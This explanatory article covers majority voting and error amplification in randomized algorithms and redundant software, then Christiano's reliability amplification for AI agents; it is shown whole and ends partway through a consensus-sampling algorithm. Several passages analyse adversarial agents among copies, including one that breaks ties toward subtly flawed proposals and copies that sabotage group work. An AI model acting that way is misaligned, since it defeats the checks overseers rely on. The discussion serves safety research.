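# Probability amplification in randomized algorithms and Christiano's reliability amplification

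## How does repeating a randomized algorithm remove its errors?

Probability amplification turns a procedure that is usually right into one that is almost always right. The user runs the procedure many times on the same input, with fresh random choices each time, and takes a majority vote of the answers. Engineers in the 1950s and 1960s studied the idea as a way to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. It later became a standard tool of complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they need. In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a related technique, reliability amplification, for AI agents that rarely misbehave. The classical result is easy to prove, and the proof shows which errors a vote removes.

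A randomized algorithm uses coin flips to decide what to do as it runs. For example, one such algorithm tests whether two long algebraic formulas are the same polynomial. Expanding both can take exponential time. It is faster to subtract one from the other and evaluate the difference at random whole numbers between 1 and 3d, where d is the highest total power that can occur. If the formulas agree, the value is always 0. If they differ, the chance of getting 0 is at most d/3d, or one in three, by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. Rao (2024), in *Lecture 15*, gives this problem, called polynomial identity testing, as a key example of a problem with a fast randomized algorithm but no known fast deterministic one.

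A single nonzero value proves that the formulas differ, so this algorithm can err in only one direction and its runs don't need a majority vote. If the formulas differ, the chance that thirteen runs all return 0 is less than one in a million. Other algorithms can err in both directions, so no single answer from them is conclusive.

BPP, short for bounded-error probabilistic polynomial time, is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomized algorithm can solve in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length) with error probability at most 1/3 on every input. *Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Turing Machines* (Gill, 1977) introduced the class. The error bound must hold for each fixed input, with the probability taken over the algorithm's coin flips. An algorithm that is always right on 99% of inputs and always wrong on the other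 1% does not meet the definition, even though it would err on only about 1% of random inputs.

A randomized algorithm becomes a deterministic program once its coin flips are fixed. Running the algorithm therefore amounts to picking a program at random from a collection of deterministic programs. The BPP condition is that on each input, at least two thirds of the collection give the right answer. The programs that give a wrong answer may differ from one input to the next.

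### The proof

If each run of a randomized algorithm is right with probability 1/2 + δ on a given input, and we run it k times with independent random bits, then the majority answer is wrong with probability at most exp(−2kδ²).

A running score can bound the chance that the majority vote fails. The score starts at 1, and each wrong run multiplies it by w while each right run divides it by w. Here w = √((1−q)/q), where q is the chance that a run is wrong, and w is greater than 1 because q is less than 1/2. The vote fails only if at least half the runs are wrong, and in that case the score ends at 1 or higher. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a quantity that is never negative reaches 1 is at most its expected value. For example, a score that averages 0.01 can reach 1 at most one time in a hundred. The chance of a failed vote is therefore at most the score's expected value.

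That expected value is easy to find, because the runs are independent, and for independent factors the expectation of the product equals the product of the expectations. One run contributes, on average,

qw + (1−q)/w = 2√(q(1−q)) = √(1 − 4δ²).

Over k runs the expected score is (1 − 4δ²)^(k/2). Since 1 − x is at most e^(−x), this is at most exp(−2kδ²), as claimed. The result is a special case of the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* states the general bound for sums of any bounded independent variables and traces it to a 1963 paper by Wassily Hoeffding.

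At a success rate of 2/3, δ is 1/6 and the bound becomes exp(−k/18), which Trevisan (2010) also derives for BPP in *Computational Complexity Handout 4*. The bound falls below one in a million at 249 runs. It is somewhat loose, since the exact binomial sum falls below one in a million a little before 200 runs. For a handful of runs it is close to useless, and at k = 3 it only limits the error to below 0.85.

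Lowering the target error from one in a million to one in a million million only doubles the number of runs, to 498. A small margin over chance, δ, has a much larger effect because the number of runs grows as 1/δ². At a success rate of 0.51, the one-in-a-million guarantee takes about 69,000 runs. Bun (2023), in *Lecture Notes 16*, tabulates the number of runs needed for inputs of length n. An algorithm with success rate 2/3 needs a number of runs proportional to n to bring its error down to 2^(−10n). One whose advantage over a coin toss is only 2^(−n) needs on the order of n·2^(2n) runs to reach an error of 2^(−n), which is impractical for all but tiny inputs. The 1/3 in the definition of BPP is therefore a convention, and any constant below 1/2 would give the same class, but the margin must not shrink exponentially as inputs grow.

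Repetition can also reduce the error enough that a single sequence of coin flips gives the right answer on every input of a given length. Trevisan proves this theorem, due to Leonard Adleman, by adding up the error probabilities. There are 2^n binary inputs of length n. If the error probability on each is at most 2^(−(n+1)), the sum is at most 1/2, so at least half of the possible coin sequences give the right answer on every input of that length. The argument shows that such a sequence exists but gives no efficient way to find it.

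### Majority of three

The smallest useful vote has three voters, and it is older than BPP. Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures that appeared in print in 1956, considered networks whose components misfire at random. He proposed to feed the same data to three identical machines and pass their outputs through a "majority organ". If each machine errs independently with probability ε, the majority is wrong when exactly two err or all three do, with probability

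3ε²(1−ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³.

A majority vote over three independent runs reduces the error probability by a larger factor when each run is already reliable. An error probability of 1/3 falls only to 7/27, about 0.26, while one of 1% falls to about 0.03%. Taking the majority of three such votes, which requires nine runs in all, reduces the 1% error to less than one in three million.

Von Neumann also allowed the voter to fail. If it does so with probability v, the output error is v + (1−2v)(3ε² − 2ε³), which can never be lower than v. For v below 1/6, repeated stages of voting bring the error to a stable level slightly above v (a voter that fails 8% of the time gives about 10%). For v of 1/6 or more, the error drifts to 1/2 and the output carries no information. In an algorithm, ordinary software counts the votes, so v is practically zero, but the limit matters wherever the component that combines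 the answers is as fallible as the components that produce them.

Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, applied the rule to computers that nobody could repair during use. Voting makes such a computer more reliable only if each part being tripled is more likely to work than fail. Their example is a machine with a 37% chance of surviving its mission. By their formula, tripling the whole machine and voting on the result lowers that chance to about 31%, because at least two of the three copies will probably fail. Splitting the same machine into 60 modules, each very likely to survive, and tripling every module separately raises the chance to 95%, assuming perfect voters.

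### How much independence the proof needs

The proof uses independence at one step, where it replaces the expectation of the product with a product of expectations. Von Neumann also assumed independence for simplicity, though he remarked that it would be "a good deal more realistic" to let malfunctions depend on each other and on the state of the network. Hardware can violate this assumption in many ways, for example through a shared power supply. Independence is easier to achieve with a randomized algorithm, because once the input is fixed, only the coin flips vary between runs, and whoever runs the algorithm can supply new ones. Reusing the same flips would produce k identical answers and leave the error at 1/3, however large k is.

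Pairwise independence lies between those extremes. Any two runs are independent, but three or more together need not be. For example, two fair coin flips and a third bit that records whether they matched are pairwise independent, but any two of them determine the third. The product step fails for such runs, but an argument from variance still works because variance depends only on pairs of runs.

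Consider the fraction of the k runs that are right. Its average is 1/2 + δ, and the vote fails only if the fraction falls short of that average by δ or more. Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability of this by the variance of the fraction divided by δ². The variance is 1/k² times the sum of each run's own variance and of the covariances between pairs of runs. Pairwise independence makes every covariance zero, and no yes-or-no variable has variance above 1/4, so the variance of the fraction is at most 1/(4k). The vote therefore fails with probability at most

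1/(4kδ²).

At a success rate of 2/3, this comes to 9/k. Guaranteeing an error probability of at most one in a million now takes nine million runs instead of 249. The error still goes to zero, but in proportion to 1/k rather than exponentially.

The reason to accept this drawback is that it saves random bits. In *On the Power of Two-Points Based Sampling*, Chor and Goldreich draw two random numbers x and y modulo a prime p and use x + y, x + 2y, x + 3y, ... as the random choices for successive runs. Any two of these numbers are independent and uniformly distributed, so two random draws are enough for millions of runs, provided p is larger than the number of runs.

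### Errors that repetition leaves in place

Taking a majority vote reduces errors only when each run has a success rate above 1/2 on the input in question. Below 1/2, repetition makes errors more likely. If a single run errs 60% of the time, the majority of three runs errs 64.8% of the time. If an algorithm answers a particular yes-or-no question correctly only one time in three, the majority of 249 runs will almost certainly be wrong.

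Majority voting can lower an algorithm's average error rate while making it less reliable on some inputs. Suppose that an algorithm is right 90% of the time on nine tenths of its inputs and 40% of the time on the remaining tenth. Its error rate over all inputs is 15%. Taking the majority answer from many runs lowers that to about 10%, but the algorithm then fails almost every time on the remaining tenth, where a single run would have been right 40% of the time.

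Repetition can also work with a threshold other than one half. Sudan (2005) considers algorithms that accept yes-inputs at a rate of at least c and no-inputs at a rate of at most s, where c is larger than s but may be below 1/2. With c = 0.3 and s = 0.1, a majority vote would answer "no" to nearly every input, but answering "yes" whenever the share of acceptances exceeds the midpoint, 0.2, reliably separates the two cases. This requires knowing c and s beforehand, and the same two bounds must hold for every input.

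Repetition doesn't help at all in the limiting case of a deterministic program that is wrong on 1% of its inputs. The 1% is a probability over inputs. The program flips no coins, so it gives the same answer every time it runs on a given input, and a majority vote over a thousand runs returns that same answer, right or wrong.

For some functions, we can correct a program that always fails on certain inputs by running it on random inputs instead. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed this method around 1990, and *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) summarizes it. Suppose f is linear, meaning that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), and a program P computes f correctly on 99% of inputs. For example, f might multiply by 7 modulo 1,000, and P might be wrong on ten of the thousand inputs, including 12. Running P on 12 will never give the right answer, but because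 f is linear, f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for every r. We can therefore pick r at random, say 345, and run P on 357 and 345. If P is correct on both, it returns 499 and 415, and the difference is 84, which is 7 times 12.

Whatever x is, r and x + r are each uniformly random over all thousand inputs, so each has a 1% chance of being one of the ten bad inputs. The chance that at least one of them is bad is therefore at most 2% for every x. Because errors now depend on the random choice of r rather than on x, majority voting can remove them. Nine repetitions, each with a new r, take eighteen calls to P and bring the error below one in a million on every input, including 12. This guarantee requires P to be wrong on less than a quarter of inputs, since otherwise the two queries could give a wrong answer half the time. The "self-testing" half of the method checks how often P errs, in part by testing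 whether P(x + y) = P(x) + P(y) at random points. That test alone is not enough, because a program that perfectly computed the wrong linear function would pass it.

This device is called random self-reduction. Feigenbaum and Fortnow, in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, define it as a way to compute f(x) from the values of f at several random points, where the distribution of each point depends only on the length of x. Polynomials of degree d over a large enough finite field have one that uses d + 1 points along a random line through x. Many functions probably have none. Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved that no NP-complete problem (one of the hardest in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check) has a random self-reduction that chooses all its points in advance, unless the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes that extends NP, collapses to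 its third level. Most complexity theorists expect that it does not.

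## What did Christiano propose, and how does it differ from a majority vote?

Christiano proposed reliability amplification to repair a weakness in what is now called iterated amplification, a larger plan for training AI systems. He published the idea in October 2016, before finishing his doctorate in learning theory in 2017 (Filan, 2021).

Iterated amplification addresses tasks that a person can neither do nor judge unaided, such as choosing between two designs for a transit system. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes it as a loop. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of an AI agent and combines the answers. Training then teaches a new agent to predict the answers this team would give. The new agent is much faster than the team and almost as good, so copies of it can help the person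 with harder questions in the next round. The method worked on five toy problems, with a hand-written program in place of the person.

Christiano calls the combining step capability amplification. In *Capability amplification*, a companion post from the same month, he imagines an agent that can't determine whether table salt or sugar dissolves better in water. A person can ask it how much of each dissolves in a liter, get back 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, and conclude that sugar is about six times as soluble. If either figure were badly wrong, the conclusion could be wrong too.

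Every additional call to an agent adds another chance of failure. If an agent misbehaves 1% of the time and one bad decision spoils the result, a combination of ten decisions fails 9.6% of the time. This example appears in *Iterated Amplification*, a textbook chapter from CeSIA, a French AI safety organization. If a new agent learns to imitate that combination, including its failures, and ten of the new agent's decisions go into the next combination, the failure rate rises to 63%. One more round takes it above 99.99%. Starting with a failure rate of one in a million instead of 1% delays this by only four rounds.

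Christiano had in mind far more than ten calls. *Capability amplification* gives the combined system a day and assumes that a single agent runs in one second, which allows 86,400 runs in sequence. If each run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 58%.

Some training methods may keep errors from building up. A reinforcement learner maximizes its average reward. If an overseer scores actions from 0 to 1 and gives an arbitrary score 1% of the time, the average score of any action shifts by at most 0.01, and the learner will still avoid terrible actions. Christiano made this point, and considered reliability amplification clearly necessary only where agents learn at least partly by imitation. Even there the evidence is mixed. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the trained agent was always less accurate than the team it imitated. Richard Möhn later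 studied how overseer failures affect the same system, and reported in *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks* that a small model became more reliable than its overseer. This is possibly because random mistakes are hard to predict, so a model that learns to predict its overseer learns the usual answer instead of the mistakes. Möhn wrote that the experiment didn't yield many insights.

### The problem stated precisely

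A policy is a rule that determines how an agent responds to every input, and Christiano calls a policy benign if it behaves acceptably on all inputs. In his setup, starting an agent means drawing a policy at random from a distribution over policies. That distribution is ε-close to benign if some distribution over benign policies lies within total variation distance ε of it. (Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.) Equivalently, a random draw yields a benign policy with probability at least 1 − ε. Otherwise, it may yield any policy, including an adversarial one that works against its user.

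Reliability amplification starts with a distribution over agents that is ε-close to benign, for some small ε. The goal is to use any number of agents drawn from it to build a new distribution that is about as capable but δ-close to benign, with δ much smaller than ε. Without the capability requirement, the problem would be trivial, since an agent that does nothing would presumably be benign.

This notion of reliability is stricter than the one in the definition of BPP, which allows the programs behind a randomized algorithm to fail on different inputs. Suppose each of 100 programs fails on a different 1% of inputs. On any input, a randomly drawn program fails with probability 1%, so a majority vote works well. Yet none of the programs is benign, so by Christiano's definition the collection is as far from benign as it could be. His definition suits agents that act many times, because an agent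 that starts out benign stays benign through any series of inputs. He treats making bad inputs rarer as a separate problem, security amplification.

### Three agents and a vote

For a single decision, Christiano's scheme draws three agents from the distribution. They talk for a while, and each proposes an action. They then hold an approval vote, in which each agent may approve any number of the three proposals. The scheme picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

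Christiano compares this with the majority of three used in fault-tolerant computing. He doesn't mention BPP, although amplification there rests on the same mathematics.

When two agents are benign and one is adversarial, the result depends on how the benign agents vote. If they can recognize good proposals, they approve each other's and reject the adversary's. Each good proposal then gets at least two approvals and the bad one gets only its author's, so a good action wins. If every agent approves only its own proposal, all three tie and the bad one wins a third of the time. If the benign agents approve everything, they always lose, because the adversary approves only its own proposal, which then gets three approvals while the others get two each.

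Let q be the chance that one bad agent prevails over two good ones. Exactly one of the three agents is bad with probability 3ε(1−ε)², which is a little under 3ε. Two or three are bad with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, as in a majority of three, and Christiano counts those cases as lost. The scheme therefore fails with probability at most

3εq + 3ε².

When ε is small, this improves on ε only if q is below 1/3. A random choice among the three proposals gives exactly q = 1/3, so the benign agents must do better than chance at recognizing each other or good actions. In principle any fixed advantage is enough, because the vote can be repeated with three teams in place of the three agents, then with three teams of teams, and so on.

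The size of the advantage matters a lot in practice. The table shows how many rounds it takes to reduce the failure rate from ε = 1% to below one in a million, assuming q stays the same in every round.

| q | Failure rate after one round (at most) | Rounds needed | Copies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 2 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 0.06% | 3 | 27 |
| 0.05 | 0.18% | 5 | 243 |
| 0.1 | 0.33% | 8 | 6,561 |
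| 0.2 | 0.63% | 19 | 1.16 billion |

In the classical vote, lowering the failure rate from one in a million to one in a trillion only doubles the number of runs. In Christiano's scheme, once the failure rate is small, each round multiplies it by about 3q and triples the number of copies. At q = 0.2, the same reduction takes 27 more rounds and over seven trillion times as many copies. Training a new agent to imitate the team after each round would avoid this growth, but the new agent could be no more reliable than the training method allows. Christiano expected the learning procedure and the human overseer to set a floor on the failure rate.

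Most of the remaining failures come from choosing badly among the proposals. At ε = 1%, all three agents are bad only once in a million draws, so a good proposal is nearly always available. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) draws the same distinction for language models that solve problems step by step. A coverage error occurs when none of the proposed steps is useful, and an identification error occurs when one is useful but the selector misses it. Sampling more proposals reduces coverage errors, but reducing identification errors requires a selector that can tell good steps from bad ones. The benign agents need the same ability to keep q low.

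### Many acceptable answers

A majority vote works because correct runs agree with each other. They always do on a yes-or-no question, but an agent that drafts a letter or plans a project has many acceptable options. Christiano gives the example of agents that pick at random among 100 answers, 99 of them good and one bad. If the agents with good answers cannot agree at all, there may be no way to tell the bad answer from the others, and the failure rate can never fall below 1%. In a plain vote among a thousand copies, each answer would get about ten votes, and the bad one would be as likely as any other to get the most.

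A recent theorem about chains of language-model calls shows how much depends on having a single right answer. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) considers n steps in a row, where one wrong step ruins the chain, and takes the most common of several sampled answers at each step. Suppose that the right answer is more likely than every wrong one by a margin of at least γ, and that there are at most A wrong answers. To keep the failure rate of the whole chain at or below δ, it is enough for the number of samples per step to grow in proportion to

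log(An/δ)/γ².

Protecting a longer chain therefore takes few extra samples per step, since the number grows only with the logarithm of n. In Christiano's example, however, all 100 answers are equally likely, so no answer has a lead and γ is zero. The theorem then gives no guarantee for any number of samples.

Christiano relies on discussion to create the missing agreement. Each agent must be able to recognize a good proposal from another, and together they must settle on one, but they don't have to think of the same action independently.

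This is harder when the agents have to take a series of actions. Suppose three agents are writing a large computer program one file at a time, and each has its own design. A vote on the first file in effect selects one agent's design. If that agent fails later, the other two can't easily take over, because they don't know how the remaining files were supposed to fit together. Holding a new vote on every file doesn't solve this. Christiano therefore requires that for any plan or other private state one agent could form alone, the group can form a consensus version that serves the same purpose. Then the others can carry on when one fails. He adds that it would be enough for pairs of agents to share such a state, provided the third could arbitrate if the two later disagreed. He gives no method for building agents that meet this requirement.

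### Unequal agents and limited time

The scheme also needs agents of roughly equal ability. Christiano imagines a distribution that usually yields a friendly human but, with probability ε, a malicious superintelligence. If two humans held a discussion with the superintelligence, it would probably influence the outcome far more than they would, even when it was wrong. The q defined above could then be close to 1.

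A capable adversary can do some harm even if its own proposal never wins. When two benign agents approve each other's proposals, those proposals tie, and the adversary can break the tie by approving one of them. Suppose each proposal has a 1% chance of containing a flaw too subtle for the benign agents to notice. A random choice between them would fail 1% of the time, but an adversary that can see the flaws will choose a flawed proposal whenever there is one, which raises the failure rate to about 2%. The overall effect is small in this example, because an adversary takes part in only about 3% of votes when ε is 1%. But the benign agents can't correct for it, because they don't see the flaws. If the adversary is no smarter than they are, they can counteract its influence by favoring the better of the two proposals.

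Each agent in Christiano's scheme also has to spend part of its limited time arguing and criticizing other proposals, which leaves less time for working out its own. Christiano did not know whether anything could make up for this loss. Classical redundancy avoids it, because repeating the algorithm multiplies the total computation by a constant and leaves each run as good as before.

### Gaining capability and reliability together

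Voting makes agents more reliable but somewhat less capable, while capability amplification makes them more capable but less reliable. The larger plan requires some combination of the two procedures that improves both reliability and capability. Christiano preferred to work on the two problems separately because he considered it strictly harder to find a form of capability amplification that never reduces reliability.

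Suppose that a round of voting divides the failure rate by R and lowers capability by Δ, and that a round of capability amplification multiplies the failure rate by R′ and raises capability by Δ′. After a rounds of capability amplification and b rounds of voting, capability has changed by aΔ′ − bΔ and the logarithm of the failure rate by a log R′ − b log R. We want the first to be positive and the second to be negative, which means that

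log R′/log R < b/a < Δ′/Δ.

A suitable ratio b/a exists exactly when the left-hand side is smaller than the right-hand side. Rearranging gives Christiano's condition:

Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

Capability amplification must therefore gain more capability than voting loses in restoring the reliability that amplification gave up.

For example, suppose capability amplification combines ten decisions, so that R′ is about 10, and gains one unit of capability. With q = 0.2, a vote divides a small failure rate by about 1.67, so five votes are needed to offset the tenfold increase in the failure rate. If each vote reduces capability by 0.15 units, the whole cycle lowers the failure rate by 22% and still gains 0.25 units. If each vote reduces it by 0.25 units, the five votes lose more capability than amplification gained. The break-even point is a loss of about 0.22 units per vote. With q = 0.01, a single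 vote divides the failure rate by about 33. Even if that vote reduces capability by 0.25 units, the cycle gains 0.75 units and lowers the failure rate by about 70%.

The best case is q = 0, where a vote reduces ε to about 3ε². The factor R is then 1/(3ε), which grows as agents become more reliable, so for small enough ε a vote lowers the failure rate overall even if it greatly reduces capability. Suppose one vote reduces capability by 2.5 units, and three tenfold rounds of capability amplification have to make up for it. Starting from ε = 1%, the vote lowers the failure rate to 0.03%, but the three rounds raise it to about 26%. Starting from 0.01%, the vote lowers it to 0.000003%, and the three rounds raise it only to 0.003%, which is lower than at the start. Christiano thought a reduction of this kind would be almost guaranteed to work for small enough ε, but he expected that real agents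 would recognize bad proposals imperfectly and that voting would reduce failures only by a constant factor.

Christiano thought it quite plausible, though by no means certain, that some procedure would satisfy the condition. He also thought that if reliability amplification did not work well, cascading failures could be fatal to attempts to build a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones. Two years later, *Iterated Amplification* (Christiano, 2018), a collection of posts on the larger plan, listed the idea under "Possible approaches".

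Christiano also implemented the approval vote in code, as part of ALBA, his candidate scheme for training an aligned reinforcement learner. He then moved the reliability problem from his list of things that would fail to his list of things that needed improvement. The code used simple stand-ins for powerful AI, so running it could not show how often real agents would let a bad proposal win. In the project's description, *alba*, Christiano called the system theoretical and warned of "deal-breaking problems" that would leave a powerful AI unaligned.

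## When do copies of one learned model fail independently?

The bound 3εq + 3ε² assumes that Christiano's scheme draws its three agents independently. The easiest way to get three agents is to run three copies of one trained model, which all have the same weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds). Whether the copies fail independently depends on where the chance of failure comes from.

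### Where chance enters

A language model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Two copies can therefore answer the same question differently. Their draws are as independent as the coin flips in two runs of a randomized algorithm.

Training also involves chance, because it usually starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order. A second training run would produce a somewhat different model. Copies of one model all come from the same run, so they share any flaws that run produced.

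The input is also random, since nobody knows in advance which questions users will ask. All copies that vote on a question receive the same one, so an unusually hard question is hard for every copy.

Christiano's setup doesn't specify whether each copy draws its own benign or adversarial policy when it starts, or training draws one policy for all copies. A single copy misbehaves with probability ε in both cases, but a majority vote fails much less often in the first. Suppose that ε = 1% and that benign copies always recognize a bad proposal. If each copy draws its own policy, a vote among three fails about 0.03% of the time. If training draws the policy, 1% of training runs produce a model whose copies are all adversarial, so the vote fails 1% of the time however many copies vote.

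Both kinds of failure can occur together. Suppose training produces an adversarial model with probability 0.1%, and each copy of a good model turns bad with probability 0.9%. A single copy again fails about 1% of the time. A vote among three copies lowers this to about 0.12%, but adding more copies cannot lower it below 0.1%.

In principle, running one model many times would show whether its failures come from sampling or from training. If they come from sampling, about one run in a hundred goes wrong. If they come from training, either every copy is adversarial or none is. However, an adversarial policy might behave well whenever it is tested, so an absence of failures would not prove that training went well.

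Christiano's assumption is demanding even if training went well. A computer generates its random draws from a starting number called a seed, and fixing the seed turns a model into a deterministic policy, just as fixing the coin flips makes a randomized algorithm deterministic. For the model to be 1%-close to benign, 99% of seeds must give a policy that behaves acceptably on every input. If even a single input makes the model fail with every seed, no seed gives a benign policy and ε is 1. The assumption therefore excludes shared errors, which most or all copies make on the same input.

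### Inputs that are hard for every copy

Software engineers faced the same problem when they tried to make programs reliable through redundancy. In N-version programming, several teams independently write a program to the same specification, and the computer takes a majority vote of the outputs. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that such programs generally do not fail independently, even if the teams never communicate.

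Their model uses a function θ(x), the proportion of all programs the teams might have written that fail on input x. For copies of a language model, θ(x) is the chance that one copy fails on x. Once x is fixed, two copies fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

If failures were independent over the whole range of inputs, the probability that both fail would be E[θ]² alone. The variance of θ is zero only if θ has the same value on practically every input, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

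Two coins can be correlated even if neither affects the other. Suppose each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and both coins are flipped under the same condition, which is equally likely to be either. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25, because seeing one land tails makes it more likely that the condition favors tails.

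The same reasoning gives the chance that a second copy fails when the first has failed. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, derive it as

E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ].

If a model fails 1% of the time on every input, the variance of its failure probability across inputs is zero, and when one copy fails, a second copy still fails only 1% of the time. If the model always fails on 1% of inputs and never on the rest, the variance is 0.0099, and when one copy fails, the second is certain to fail too.

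The table compares five models on yes-or-no questions. A single copy of each has an overall failure rate of 1%.

| When one copy fails | Both of two copies fail | Majority of three fails | Majority of unlimited copies fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time on every input | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0% |
| 10% of the time on 10% of inputs | 0.1% | 0.28% | 0% |
| 50% of the time on 2% of inputs | 0.5% | 1% | 1% |
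| 60% of the time on 1.67% of inputs | 0.6% | 1.08% | 1.67% |
| Always on 1% of inputs | 1% | 1% | 1% |

An ordinary test with one attempt per question would give all five models the same score. Telling them apart requires several attempts at each question.

Even mild variation in θ can make voting much less effective. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a hypothetical case in which about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and each of the remaining inputs causes at most 10% of programs to fail. The average failure rate is about 2 in 10,000. If failures were independent, a vote among five programs would reduce that rate to below one in a billion. With the variation in θ, five programs reduce it only by a factor of about a hundred, and it takes seventeen to get below one in a billion.

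### The limit of unlimited voting

In that example, voting could still remove all the errors eventually, because θ(x) was below 1/2 on every input. With two possible answers, a large enough vote is almost certainly wrong wherever θ(x) is above 1/2. For an odd number of voters, Eckhardt and Lee show that the failure rate approaches

P(θ > 1/2) + ½P(θ = 1/2).

Adding voters can therefore increase the failure rate, as it does for the model in the table that fails 60% of the time on some inputs. It can also lower the rate at first and then raise it. Eckhardt and Lee give an example in which seven versions fail less often than any smaller or larger number. Additional votes quickly remove errors on the easier inputs, but they also make the vote more consistently wrong on inputs where most versions fail. Adding voters can increase the failure rate even when the average version rarely fails. It cannot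 do so if θ(x) never exceeds 1/2, though this condition is not necessary.

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that, on any fixed problem, the winning answer converges to the model's most common answer as the number of samples grows. If that answer is wrong, more samples make the vote more likely to pick it.

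### Christiano's reply and security amplification

Readers raised these difficulties in the comments under Christiano's 2016 post. One objected that the method relies on independent results, so combining three identical agents wouldn't help. Rohin Shah noted that voting would make matters worse on any question where the agent usually fails. Shah could make sense of the proposal if it was about an agent's motivation, which might be good or bad regardless of the question. But Shah expected particular inputs to cause bad motivation, and asked why any chance of failure would remain if the agents only saw inputs too simple to cause it.

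Christiano replied that his definition requires a policy to be benign on all inputs, and he left failures on a small fraction of inputs to security amplification. His reply makes the assumption explicit but gives no reason to expect a trained model to satisfy it.

In a later post, Christiano gave an example of each kind of failure, with himself as the agent. On one day in a million, he might feel an irresistible urge to destroy the world. If many copies of him worked together, it would be very unlikely for more than one to feel the urge on the same day, so the others could stop that copy. A clever argument might also persuade him to sabotage the group's work. If ten copies saw the argument, it would persuade all ten.

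Security amplification aims to make bad inputs harder to find. Christiano measures security by how hard it is to find a bad input, rather than by the share of inputs that are bad, because an attacker can search for them. If the search is exponentially hard, nobody will come across one in practice.

His proposed method, meta-execution, divides an input into small pieces so that no copy sees all of it. Suppose an agent fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". A separate copy could read each word of a sentence containing the phrase, and other copies could work out what the sentence means by asking questions about its parts. The phrase might still turn up by accident in the copies' messages, but they can vary their wording at random, which makes it hard for an attacker to force this. Christiano hoped reliability amplification could then deal with the small remaining chance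 of failure.

Random self-reduction also avoids running a program on the bad input itself, and it has been proven to work for linear functions. The argument for meta-execution is only informal. Christiano later added a note that meta-execution could not work on its own, although he still found the basic approach plausible.

Accounts of reliability amplification don't always mention these conditions. The textbook by CeSIA illustrates the method with three instances of the same language model, which examine a patient's symptoms and vote on a diagnosis. Voting would help if the model occasionally picked the wrong disease by chance, but if it consistently mistook one disease for another, all three instances would probably agree on the wrong diagnosis. The textbook also suggests checking the result with a different algorithm or a rule-based system, which might catch such an error.

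### Using different models

Training several models separately keeps one bad training run from corrupting every voter, but some inputs are still harder than others. The variance term remained in Eckhardt and Lee's analysis even though the programs came from independent teams.

It may help more to train the models in different ways, so that they find different inputs hard. Popov and Littlewood describe an extension of the theory to two development methods, A and B, each with its own θ. The probability that a program from each fails on the same input is

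E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance can be negative, and then the programs fail together less often than independent ones would. For example, if three models each always fail on a separate 1% of inputs, at least two of them are right on every input, so a majority vote never fails. If all three always fail on the same 1%, the majority vote fails on that 1% too, so it is no more reliable than a single model.

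Evidence from AI-written software suggests that different models still share many errors. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested 48 programs written with various combinations of coding agent, language model and programming language. Programs failed together on 429 of a million test cases, about 3.7 times as many as expected if their failures were independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that changing the model helped far more than changing the programming language or the prompt, but no combination was more reliable than the strongest single model. Voting can easily be less reliable than using the best model alone, because two weaker models that make the same mistake will outvote a stronger one that is right.

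Christiano had also considered using many models to predict human behavior reliably. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of his overall plan, described the idea in a 2018 exchange between them. Developers would train a million predictors, diverse enough that at least one was likely to predict faithfully. Wherever the predictions differed, the developers would check what a human actually did and discard the predictors that had done badly. This method needs only one good predictor rather than a majority, but it requires a way to identify the bad ones.

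Yudkowsky doubted that this was practical. A bad predictor could move one millionth of its probability to harmful messages, so each comparison with a real human would lower its odds by only about one part in a million. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 against it would take about seven million comparisons, each requiring a person to think for a day. Christiano's best guess was that a clever method would need only a constant number of comparisons for each bad predictor.

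They agreed that a millionfold increase in computation would be unacceptable. One way to reduce the computation was to represent the predictors implicitly instead of running each one separately. By the time of the exchange, Christiano had become "quite pessimistic" about training such an implicit ensemble, partly because he thought even a million predictors would not be enough, though he was not confident of this. He had become more optimistic about verifying models and making their inner workings transparent.

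### Consensus sampling

A more recent proposal combines a handful of different models and may decline to answer. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that at least s out of k models are safe, without knowing which ones. Their algorithm needs to be able to draw samples from each model and to compute how likely each model is to produce a given output. It runs for at most R rounds:

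1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Accept y with probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these values divided by the average of all k.
4. If y is rejected, start another round. After R rejections, give no answer.

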